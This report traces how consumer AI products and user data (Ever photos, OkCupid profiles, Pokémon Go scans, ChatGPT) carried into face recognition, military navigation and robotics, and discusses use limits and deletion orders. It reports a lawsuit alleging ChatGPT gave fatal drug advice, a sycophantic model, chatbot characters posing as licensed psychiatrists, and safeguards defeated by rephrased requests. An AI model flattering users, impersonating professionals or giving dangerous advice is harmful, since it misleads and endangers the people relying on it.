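# How low-stakes consumer AI products build capabilities later used in high-stakes settings

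## What does it mean for a harmless product to build capabilities for serious uses?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often sell it first as something light, such as a game, a photo filter, a companion to chat with or a homework assistant. Some of these companies, or their customers, later use related technology in policing, war, medicine, cybersecurity or robotics. Products as different as an app that makes up bedtime stories and a system that guides a drone can share data, methods, money or the trained model itself. For example, OpenAI, the company behind the chat assistant ChatGPT, partnered with two defence firms that the Pentagon had picked to compete in developing voice-controlled software for drone swarms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). People familiar with the plan said that OpenAI's technology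 would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not be used for operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting.

Whether consumer products help to build systems for serious uses is partly a factual question. For them to help, something has to pass from the product to the system and make a difference there. If it does, that raises the policy question of whether keeping a product in a harmless field limits the danger at all.

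### Stakes belong to a use

A use of AI is low-stakes when any single mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. It is high-stakes when one failure or misuse can cause serious or irreversible harm. The labels apply to uses rather than models, because one model can have both kinds of use. If a chat assistant is wrong about which band recorded a song, somebody loses a point in a quiz, but if the same assistant is wrong about how much of a sedative is safe to take with another drug, somebody may die.

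A May 2026 lawsuit alleges that a chatbot used for everyday tasks also gave dangerous advice about drugs. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in 2025, and his parents have sued OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. ClickOrlando's *ChatGPT blamed for teen's drug overdose death* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT for everything from homework to pop culture. The complaint, which Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes in more detail, alleges that the chatbot at first refused his questions about drugs, began answering them after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and eventually suggested an anti-anxiety drug to relieve nausea from a herbal one. The family says the combination killed him. OpenAI replied that he had used a version no longer available and that ChatGPT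 is not a substitute for medical care.

People have moved from light to serious uses of consumer AI, whether or not the allegations are true. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which promotes the use of AI in healthcare, reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare and that more than 40 million people ask about it every day. The stakes of these messages vary. Up to 1.9 million a week are about American health insurance, where a person can often catch and correct a mistake. The document also describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother suddenly lost vision. She typed in her mother's symptoms, and ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke.

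Products made purely for entertainment can also drift into serious uses. Character.AI lets users create characters to talk to. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer observed in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023) that a company can launch an AI "friend" much faster than an AI "doctor". Pennsylvania has since sued the company. According to the state's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, investigators found characters that claimed to be licensed psychiatrists, including one that gave an invalid licence number.

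European law also classifies AI systems by their use. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tie that status to a system's role in a regulated product or to a list of sensitive uses. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of software that grades students, which is high-risk at a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification. The Act goes by "intended purpose", which a passage quoted by the law firm Freshfields defines as the use specified in the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. Regulators can work with that rule, but the harm depends on how a product is actually used, which can differ from what the provider intended,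 as it did if the Nelson family's account is right.

Safety engineers have for decades assessed systems in the setting where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it moves close to frail people, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. The paper uses the term "downstream" safety for this kind of assessment and contrasts it with "upstream" safety work, in which developers of large AI models test what a model can do with little regard to where anyone will use it.

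The upstream habit is reasonable because a developer cannot list in advance every setting in which a general-purpose model will be used. Such a model can perform many unrelated tasks, and the AI Act's definition, as the European Commission explains it, applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

### How a model gets its abilities

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model's abilities, whatever product those abilities first appeared in.

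The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model mostly learns to predict the next word. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

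Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but adapting it to a new field costs far less. A company that has built a general model to run a chat service has therefore already paid for the most expensive part of a medical or military model. Developers can also transfer abilities without copying a model's weights, through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

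An AI product includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other applications. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action.

### Five channels

A consumer product can contribute to a high-stakes system through data, feedback, revenue, transferable skills or tools for taking action. Each of these leaves different traces, so each requires different evidence.

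People who use a consumer product create data that a developer can use to train another system. Examples include photographs, conversations, recorded games, and the scans of real places made by players of the phone game Pokémon Go. The best evidence that this has happened is a document that lists the dataset among the later system's training material, such as a technical paper, a contract or a court filing. Terms of service that permit reuse are much weaker evidence, since the company may never have reused the data.

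Feedback is information about which outputs users like. It is explicit when users rate an answer on purpose and implicit when the developer infers it from what they do, such as keeping or deleting an edit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that repeatedly updating a model on feedback lets its abilities accumulate across training rounds. Companies call this loop a data flywheel, in which users produce data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. To show that the flywheel helped a serious use, someone has to test the model on the serious task before and after training on the feedback. Rising user ratings are not enough, because people also reward flattery. Engadget described GPT-4o, the model in the Nelson case, as "notoriously sycophantic".

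Revenue pays for chips and researchers, and a popular product also attracts investors. Shazeer said in his conversation with Wang that to spend a billion dollars on a model where others spend a million, a developer has "to show a massively valuable application". The money is hard to trace because income from a story app and investment from a pension fund buy the same chips. Accounts showing that consumer income covers a large share of training costs would be real evidence that the product funds capabilities for serious uses, but merely having both subscribers and a defence contract is not.

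Skills transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The usual concern is code, since systems that write working software also help create malware. Researchers can test for transfer by training one copy of a model on the harmless task, leaving a second copy unchanged, and testing both on the dangerous task. Without the unchanged copy, they can't tell whether the model gained the skill from the harmless task or already had it from pre-training.

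Tools for acting are another channel. A model that only returns text affects the world through whoever reads it. An affordance is a tool, permission or connection that lets the model act on something outside the conversation, such as a browser, a payment account or a drone's command channel. The software that lets a model book a restaurant table may, with changes, also let it operate a company's servers. Finding the same connecting software, or the same training in how to use tools, in both the consumer product and the serious one would be evidence for this channel.

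### How direct the link is, and whether it mattered

Cases vary widely in how directly the consumer product is connected to the high-stakes system. Direct reuse means that the same data, model or weights went into both. Carry-over means that only a method, a team or money passed between them. An inferred link rests on resemblance, timing or common ownership, with no documented reuse or carry-over.

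The drone project is direct reuse if "OpenAI's technology" means a model that also runs in ChatGPT, but carry-over if it means a separate speech system that the same engineers built for the project.

Direct reuse can carry over a model's weaknesses as well as its skills. McDermid and colleagues point out that two "different" models that learned from the same data will probably have similar limitations. A fault that was a nuisance in a game may reappear in a setting where it is dangerous.

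These categories don't measure how much a link mattered. A reused dataset counts as direct reuse even if it added almost nothing, while revenue counts only as carry-over even if the whole project depended on it. The counterfactual test is whether the capability would have arrived at about the same time without the consumer product. Suppose a drone maker trains its navigation software partly on images from a game and ships it in 2026. If the company could have bought similar images elsewhere and shipped two months later, the game saved it two months, but if there was no substitute and it couldn't have shipped until 2031, the game saved it five years.

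The answer also depends on whose capability is in question. A company might have developed a capability entirely through its story app while a rival with government funding was only a few months behind. The app would then have mattered greatly to the company, but it would have brought forward the first appearance of the capability by only those few months. Researchers can partly test for such effects by retraining a model without the consumer data, or by looking for competitors that reached the same level with no consumer business. However, nobody can rerun the history of an industry, so judgements about the industry as a whole are usually very uncertain.

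### Limits on use and limits on capability

If capabilities do pass from harmless products to serious ones, an obvious response is domain-limited deployment, which means offering a system only for a named field or purpose. A company can do this through contracts, product design, access controls, or training.

A use limit restricts what people may do with a model without changing its abilities, while a capability limit restricts the abilities themselves. A clause that forbids medical use is a use limit. A trained refusal is usually one too, even though it looks like a capability limit, because a model that declines a question about drugs may still have the answer in its weights. Users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers who want a capability limit might instead remove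 dangerous material from the data before pre-training so that, if the removal works, the model can't produce the harmful output however the request is phrased.

The distinction corresponds to two ways of arguing that a model is safe. Engineers in aviation or healthcare write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal to do the same for advanced AI. An "inability" argument is that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, and a "control" argument is that existing measures prevent one. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong inability argument without seeing far more of a model's workings than is now realistic. When testers fail to draw out a dangerous skill, the model may lack it, or the testers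 may not have been good enough to find it.

Researchers disagree about how much AI safety work should focus on the model itself. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarises an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many safety measures belong in the surrounding system or the context of deployment, but argues that some belong in the model.

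The case for use limits looks strongest when the system is very narrow. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the hypothetical example of a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". This use limit is about as strong as one could ask for, since it holds however capable the model is, but it lasts only as long as the model stays in that system. Anyone who copies the weights and connects them to something else gets the model's full abilities back. This is normal for models whose weights are public, which seems to favour the reply over Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for those models.

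A limit on where a product is meant to operate is a safety boundary only if it holds against people who want to cross it, including the company that set it, whose commercial interests may change. It also has to remain effective after fine-tuning and as the product gains new tools and customers, and its failure rate has to be low enough for the harm involved. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineering may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to get round the safeguards of large models have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the context of use.

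A boundary between domains must also cover the channels through which capabilities move, such as licensing. For example, a story app's model might refuse every question about weapons, but its owner could license the weights to a defence contractor, who fine-tunes the refusals away. The app's restrictions still work on its own users, but they don't keep the model's capabilities out of defence work.

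## How did photos from consumer apps come to train face recognition?

Data is among the easiest of the five channels to trace. Regulators and journalists have followed photos from three consumer apps into commercial face-recognition systems, so we know fairly exactly what passed from one to the other. The apps are Ever, which stored family pictures; OkCupid, a dating site; and FindFace, which matched strangers' faces to social media profiles.

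### From a photo to a match

A face-recognition system first finds the face in a picture and crops it. A neural network then turns the crop into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called a face embedding. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features like the length of a nose. The system compares faces by the distance between their embeddings, which should be small when the photos show the same person and large when they don't.

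The network acquires this property in training. One common method takes three photos at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and computes a penalty:

*penalty = max(0, distance between the same person's photos − distance to the other person's photo + margin)*

Suppose two photos of Anna are 0.9 apart, the first is 0.8 from a photo of Maria, and the margin is 0.2. The penalty is then 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this penalty, which pulls Anna's photos together and pushes Maria's away, until Maria's photo is at least 0.2 farther from Anna's first photo than Anna's second photo is. After millions of such adjustments, the network can also tell apart people who never appeared in its training photos.

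To search for someone, the system computes the vector of a new photo and compares it with the stored vectors of known people, called the gallery. If the distance to a stored vector is below a set threshold, the system reports a match. The gallery is separate from the training data, so a police force can use its own gallery of suspects with a network trained on strangers' holiday photos.

Sorting a family album and searching for a suspect rely on the same comparison, but a false match in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Searching more faces produces more false matches. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a search through 10 million faces will produce about ten.

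Everyday photos are valuable for training because the network has to learn what stays the same about a face while everything else changes. Passport pictures mostly show people from the front in even light. A personal photo collection may show the same woman at 20 and at 30, in sunglasses, half turned away or in a dark restaurant, which is closer to what a surveillance camera records. The training photos also need labels showing which ones are of the same person, and users of a photo app add those labels for free.

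### Ever

About 12 million people installed Ever, an app for storing and organizing photos. In 2017 its owner, Everalbum, added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and let users tag each face with a name. The company also used the photos to develop face recognition for sale to other businesses, first under the name Ever AI and later Paravision.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, investigated Everalbum. Its *Complaint*, announced in January 2021, describes how the company built four training datasets between September 2017 and August 2019. Together they contained millions of faces from users' photos, and each also included faces from public datasets. The company's scripts left out faces that were blurry or too small, and kept only people with a minimum number of pictures under the same tag. Users who tagged people in their photos were therefore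 also labelling training data.

Everalbum tested the models from the first two datasets and threw them away. It sent the third model to the US standards agency NIST, which compares the accuracy of face-recognition systems. The fourth model went into both the Ever app and Paravision's commercial product, offered for security, access control and payments. Everalbum limited the fourth dataset to photos of people who had agreed to face recognition in the app, but the pop-up that asked them mentioned only automatic albums of "you and your friends".

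This is direct reuse, and the evidence for it is unusually strong. Paravision settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, but it had already acknowledged in *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service* (2020) that it used the data to train models for both consumers and businesses.

It is less certain whether a model trained on Ever photos reached a high-stakes customer. *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business* (Solon and Farivar, 2019) reported that the company was promising military clients that it could "enhance surveillance capabilities", but had not yet signed up any police, military or national security agency. In May 2020 the US Air Force gave Paravision an award to deploy face recognition at its software development unit, Kessel Run. Biometric Update's *Paravision face biometrics contract with US Air Force expands* confirms the date and describes the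 work as building access and facility security. The award came nine months after Everalbum assembled the fourth dataset, so the Air Force may well have received one of these models. Neither account identifies the model, so the link to the military is an inference.

It is harder to judge how much the photos mattered, partly because the company's own account changed with its circumstances. In 2019 it advertised a private collection of 13 billion photos and videos, and its chief executive, Doug Aley, told Solon and Farivar that a collection that size was incredibly valuable. (The training sets held far fewer images, since the FTC counted faces in the millions.) A year later, under criticism for using the photos, the company credited its accuracy to its skill in AI.

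What happened next gives some support to the later view. In a sworn report to the FTC in May 2022, Paravision said it now trained its products only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. It also claimed its technology still ranked among the best in the world. If so, other photos could replace Ever's within about two years. But the app had also led the company into face recognition, which its engineers first worked on because Ever's users wanted their albums sorted. After the company announced its new direction in 2017, investors put in $16 million, more than half of all it had raised by 2019. From this record, I wouldn't call Ever's photos indispensable, but they probably helped the company enter the market sooner.

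### OkCupid

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI start-up Clarifai, emailed one of the founders of the dating site OkCupid to ask for pictures, writing that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no agreement restricting what it could do with them. The two companies did no business together, but OkCupid's founders had personally invested in Clarifai.

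OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the company did not tell its users. Zeiler disclosed the arrangement in The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019), saying that Clarifai had used the images to build a service that estimated the age, sex and race of faces. Dating profiles suit that purpose well because they often list the user's age, sex and race. The FTC alleges that OkCupid continued to tell users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

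Clarifai directly reused the photos to train its face-analysis models, according to the man who ran the company. Who used those models, and for what, is mostly unknown. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had trained on the photos or how long they were in use.

Clarifai also worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, but no documented connection links the OkCupid photos to that project beyond the company itself. In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that the project used "the same widely-available version" of the company's technology that any business could use. That is good evidence that a commercial product passed into military work, but it doesn't show that the military version included anything trained on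 OkCupid photos. Clarifai sold other kinds of image recognition, and finding objects in aerial video is a different task from guessing the age of a face. The FTC's complaint does not mention Maven.

### FindFace

FindFace let users photograph a stranger and search for their profile on VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Some people used it to expose and harass sex workers, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow rolls out live facial recognition system*. The app's maker, NtechLab, eventually closed the app and focused on businesses and governments. Moscow began testing live face recognition with NtechLab's technology in 2017, and the city's information technology department signed a contract with the company in January 2020. NtechLab said its payment was at least $3.2 million.

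The public evidence does not show that Moscow's cameras run on a model trained with VK photos. The app compared each new photo with a gallery of VK profiles, but NtechLab could have trained the network on entirely different data. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* describes the original app as scraping VK, meaning that it collected the profiles automatically, but does not report that the company trained on them.

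It also isn't clear how much software the two products shared. An account of the Moscow launch on Predictive Analytics World calls the city's software FindFace, the app's name. But Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest* cites a report that NtechLab developed the city's technology from scratch instead of licensing the core of its existing security product. The safest classification is carry-over, because the same company took its experience and reputation from a consumer app to a surveillance contract.

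Moscow would probably have had face recognition without the app, because the city did not depend on a single supplier. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) reports, based on contracts published by a company under the mayor's office, that the system initially ran three algorithms and later added a fourth from another developer. The early fame may have mattered much more to NtechLab. According to VSquare, its chief executive said in October 2023 that its system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021.

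### Deleting the models

If a company trains a model on photos it should not have used, deleting only the photos does little, because the model's weights retain what it learned from them. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2021) described the FTC's settlement with Everalbum as apparently the first in which the agency required a company to delete technology developed from improperly obtained data as well as the data itself.

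The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, and required the company to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also had to destroy the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them. Read literally, "in part" covers a newer model that the company fine-tuned from an Ever-trained one, since the users' photos helped shape its weights. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model trained on new photos that an Ever-trained model had sorted.

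The order could not remove what the engineers had learned. By the time they built the fourth dataset, they had been through two failed models and a NIST test, and presumably had a better idea of which photos to keep and how to train on them. The company also kept its staff, its investors' money and its customers. In March 2022, ten months after the order became final, Paravision (2022) announced an agreement to support a Pentagon programme that prepares data for AI. The company had stopped using Ever's photos by then, so deletion worked in the narrow sense, but it did not end the company's defence work, which the order was not intended to do.

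Another weakness is that the deletion clause has no separate procedure for recalling copies of models that customers already hold. Clarifai said in 2018 that its government customers did not use its infrastructure, which illustrates how a vendor's software can end up on machines the vendor doesn't control. Outsiders can also do little to check that a company has deleted everything. The FTC can demand records and interview staff, but it initially relies on the company's sworn statement.

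The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 was much weaker. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It includes no fine, which the FTC had no authority to impose for these violations, and it doesn't require the companies to delete anything. It doesn't bind Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's summary, the order also lacks the compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders.

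Reuters reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, and nine days later told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on it. Deleting the models matters more for stopping further use, but Clarifai gave that assurance to a member of Congress who had no order to enforce.

By then more than eleven years had passed since the transfer, nearly five of them before the *Times* article prompted an investigation. In May 2022 the FTC had to ask a court to make Match hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The settlement came almost four years later. The FTC alleges that the companies tried to obstruct its investigation. Everalbum, by comparison, came under a final order 21 months after it assembled its last dataset.

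Deletion has much less effect after such a delay. Face recognition improved enormously between 2014 and 2026, so by 2026 a company would have had little commercial use for a model from 2014. Clarifai had already spent any income from the model, and its engineers had applied anything they learned from it to later work. Deletion would still matter if Clarifai had kept training new models on the photos or building on the old weights, but the company has not disclosed whether it did.

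Both cases were also based on broken promises to users. The FTC charged Everalbum with misleading people about its face-recognition setting and about deleting their photos, and OkCupid with sharing data against its own policy. Neither charge depended on what the resulting models could be used for. Zeiler told the *Times* that Clarifai had a separate deal to train on images from a large social network, whose terms of service allowed it. Photos obtained that way can train the same kind of model, but an order based on a broken privacy promise would not cover them.

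## How does data from video games reach drones and robots?

Players of Pokémon Go, a phone game about catching virtual creatures in real places, gave its maker, Niantic, permission to keep videos they filmed of their surroundings. Niantic used the videos to train software that works out where a camera is. Niantic Spatial, a spin-off, is now combining that software with a defence contractor's software for use where satellite navigation fails. Another company, General Intuition, trains models on recordings of people playing video games, which provide examples of people deciding what to do. It wants the models to control robots.

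### Finding a position from a picture

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals. It is accurate to about five metres in the open, according to Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities*, but less accurate near tall buildings, which reflect the signals. An enemy can also jam the signals or broadcast false ones. A visual positioning system instead compares camera images with a model of places whose coordinates are known.

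The system picks out distinctive points in the picture, such as the corner of a window, and matches them to points in the map. Suppose the map shows that the two sides of a doorway are 2 metres apart, and they appear 100 pixels apart in a picture taken straight on. If the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, then

*distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the picture = 1,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 20 metres*

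Points at other distances and angles narrow down where the camera is and which way it faces. In practice, the system uses many points at once and looks for the position and orientation that best fit where they all appear. The result is six numbers, three for position and three for orientation.

Older maps store the points themselves, but Niantic also stores places in the weights of small neural networks (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024, *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*). Each network compresses thousands of pictures of one location and can then work out where a new picture was taken to within centimetres. By November 2024, Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks. Their main weakness is that they can't handle views unlike those in their training pictures. For example, a network trained only on the front of a church can't locate a camera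 behind it. Niantic therefore planned a "large geospatial model" that would pool what the local networks had learned, so that pictures of thousands of other churches would help locate the camera behind this one.

The calculation takes a moment, and a robot may move in that time. According to Niantic's *VPS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the device tracks its own motion and adds the change to the answer when it arrives.

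A harder problem is that visual positioning has usually needed a rough starting location, normally from GPS. Tory Smith, Niantic Spatial's director of product management, acknowledges this in the company's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026). Dense tree cover, deserts and open sea also cause trouble because they have few distinctive features. A newer version, VPS 2.0, estimates position and heading even in places nobody has scanned, using ordinary maps, terrain models and the device's other sensors. However, Hayden's *Ground Truth* (2026) limits the claim of near-centimetre precision to places already scanned.

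### From PokéStops to a defence contractor

Before players had made any scans, Carter and Egliston (2020) raised concerns in *Why Pokémon Go's plan to 3D-scan the world is dangerous* about what a games company might do with images of its players' surroundings. From 2021, players could earn items in Pokémon Go by filming PokéStops, the real landmarks that the game uses as meeting points. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that players had to accept extra terms, which gave Niantic a licence to the footage that it could pass on to other companies. According to Niantic, playing the game without scanning did not contribute to the models.

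Niantic therefore had a kind of consent that OkCupid never obtained for the dating photos it gave to Clarifai. But players may not have understood what they were agreeing to. Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player who had scanned the inside of his apartment, told the newspaper Trouw that he had never imagined a military use (reported in NL Times, *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology*, 2026).

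In 2025 Niantic sold its games business for $3.5 billion to Scopely, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund ultimately owns. The mapping business became Niantic Spatial, which kept the scans and started with $250 million. Its technology was then "very much purpose-built for augmented reality and games", Smith said in GeekWire's *From Pokémon GO to physical AI*. The game continued to send data to Niantic Spatial for a while after the sale, according to the fan site Pokémon GO Hub's *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*. In June 2026 Niantic Spatial said that the game had stopped offering scans and no longer shared data with it, in a statement published in Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?*.

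Niantic Spatial announced its partnership with Vantor in December 2025. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, supplies satellite imagery and related software to American defence and intelligence agencies. The two companies want drones, vehicles and people to share one set of coordinates when GPS is unavailable.

The announcement (Vantor, 2025) assigns air and ground positioning to different software, a detail that many headlines about Pokémon and drones leave out. Vantor's software, Raptor, locates aircraft by matching their camera feeds to Vantor's own terrain data, which comes from satellite images. Niantic Spatial's model locates users on the ground. In this design, a flying drone doesn't get its own position from anything trained on Pokémon Go. The scans could still affect what the drone does, because a soldier or ground robot located by Niantic Spatial's software could send it a target's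 coordinates. The division may not be permanent, since Hayden lists drones among the machines that VPS 2.0 can locate.

The companies planned field tests for early 2026, and in June they still described the partnership as being in its early stages. Niantic Spatial's other military work is also mostly preparation for sales. The company names defence as one of its three main markets. Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that its positioning system was "award-ready" on a US Army marketplace, which makes the system easier for the Army to buy but isn't a purchase. In February 2026, Vantor won an Army contract worth up to $217 million for terrain data used in training simulations. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* found no public evidence that the contract will involve the scans.

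### Thirty billion images

NL Times and DroneXL both report that players made about 30 billion scans. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) gives the same number, but for images rather than scans. Gioino's figure matches Niantic Spatial's statement that it trained its model on "30+ billion posed real-world images from ground and overhead sensors".

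The figure of 30 billion must refer to images rather than scans. Brachmann and Prisacariu wrote in 2024 that Niantic received about a million scans a week, each containing hundreds of images. At that rate, collecting 30 billion scans would take nearly 600 years. If each scan held 300 images, players would produce 30 billion images in about two years.

The company's wording also means that some of the pictures came from overhead sensors, not players. How many came from the game is not public. "Posed" means that each image comes with the position and angle of the camera that took it. A positioning system has to learn to work these out from the image, so players were supplying labels along with pictures, much as Ever's users did when they tagged their relatives.

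### Sharing the data and sharing the model

Niantic Spatial denies that Pokémon Go data is training military drones. It told the games site IGN that its agreement with Vantor did not include sharing players' data, and that Vantor has no access to the data behind Niantic's models, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*. Vantor told Trouw that it would not use the game's data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Some days later, both companies told the Guardian that Vantor had not received the scans but that Niantic had used them to train its foundation models, the general models on which it builds its products (Taylor, 2026, *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*).

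These statements can all be true. If a company shares data, the recipient can watch the videos or train any model on them. If it shares only a model, or a service that runs the model, the recipient can use what the model learned without seeing the videos. The denial therefore matters for privacy, because it means nobody at Vantor can look around De Hingh's apartment. But players could still contribute to a military system through the model alone.

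Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, told Trouw that such contributions are hard to trace. He said a developer starts with one dataset and adds many others until the original data is no longer recognizable in the model. The site DroneXL concludes from this that proving whether a scan is in the model becomes "nearly impossible".

That describes well what an outsider could learn by inspecting the weights, but training records and the company's own statements can also provide evidence. Niantic Spatial has already conceded that the scans contributed to its technology. A spokesperson told Gioino that the first version of the positioning system was built using scans from games, but added that "no single source defines the model". Brian McClendon, the company's chief technology officer, told Science News Explores that players who made scans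 had helped create technology that would soon steer robots around cities.

It is unclear how much the players' scans contributed to the version that Vantor will use. Niantic Spatial told Trouw that the scans trained an "early version" of its model. If engineers have kept updating the same weights since then, the military system would reuse the players' data. If they trained a new model from scratch on other images, only their methods and experience would have carried over. A regulator could find out by demanding the training records, as the Federal Trade Commission could in the Ever case.

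Some of Niantic's models are also easier to trace than van den Hoven's account suggests. A local network that maps one town square must have been trained on pictures of that square, and if only players filmed it, players took those pictures. His argument applies better to the large geospatial model, which combines pictures from all over the world.

### How much the scans mattered

Van den Hoven told Trouw that the system would never have developed so quickly "without the huge number of scans from all those gamers". The scans are unusually useful because people took them on foot, at different times of day and year, and often in places that a mapping car can't reach.

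The main way the game could help an army is probably by training a model to find positions from images, since a map of PokéStops would be of little use in a war zone where nobody had played. Engineers train the model in places that players filmed thoroughly, where they can check its answers, and it learns to find positions from much poorer images elsewhere. McClendon described the players' data to Gioino as "very high-quality ground training data for other lower-quality datasets".

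Aircraft would have come to navigate by camera even without data from video games. Vantor launched Raptor ten months before it announced the partnership. DroneXL reports that FirePoint, a Ukrainian drone maker, went through seven generations of navigation systems in about three years, and that the latest uses a cheap night camera to match the terrain. A downed Russian drone also carried a system that compared its camera feed with stored images of the ground.

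The scans probably mattered more for positioning at street level, where satellite images show little of what a person or robot sees. But Niantic also had mapping experience through its founder, John Hanke, who had run Keyhole, the company whose software later became Google Earth. Keyhole took money in 2003 from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm financed by the CIA. Niantic Spatial told Gioino that it increasingly trains its model on data from business customers. The game may have saved the company years of collecting images, but there is no public estimate of how many.

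Volunteers might also have knowingly supplied such pictures. In 2011 Kathleen Tuite, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, released Photo City, a game in which players photographed buildings to make a virtual map and saw their own sections appear on it. Tuite told Science News Explores that Pokémon Go never gave her similar feedback on the scans she made for it.

### Tests on real machines

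Smith gave the most specific result for the military system. He said on a conference panel that early tests had shown "up to a 70% reduction in error" and accuracy of roughly 1.5 metres in many scenarios, compared with about five metres for GPS in good conditions. The two figures may be the same result, since cutting five metres by 70% leaves 1.5. Smith did not say how many tests the companies ran, where, or on which machines. It is also unclear how the system performs under jamming, the situation it is meant for.

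Delivery robots are a less secretive application. Coco Robotics has about 1,000 of them, and Gioino reports that Niantic Spatial's model is being deployed to guide the fleet. But Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, described the collaboration as "very early" and said the company was still working out how to add the technology to what it already had. The model could help because a city pavement is often little more than a metre wide, so GPS with a five-metre error can't show whether a robot is on the pavement or in the road. Niantic Spatial advertises an accuracy of about 15 centimetres. A useful test would compare how often the robots take a wrong turn or stop at the wrong door with the system on and off, but neither company offers that comparison in these accounts.

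Good results from Coco's delivery robots would be only modest evidence that the technology would work in war. Battlefields have conditions that delivery robots rarely encounter, such as smoke, camouflage and streets that no longer match the map because shelling has destroyed the buildings. Positioning errors that merely annoy a customer when a robot stops at the wrong door can also get somebody killed in a military operation.

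### Learning from how people play

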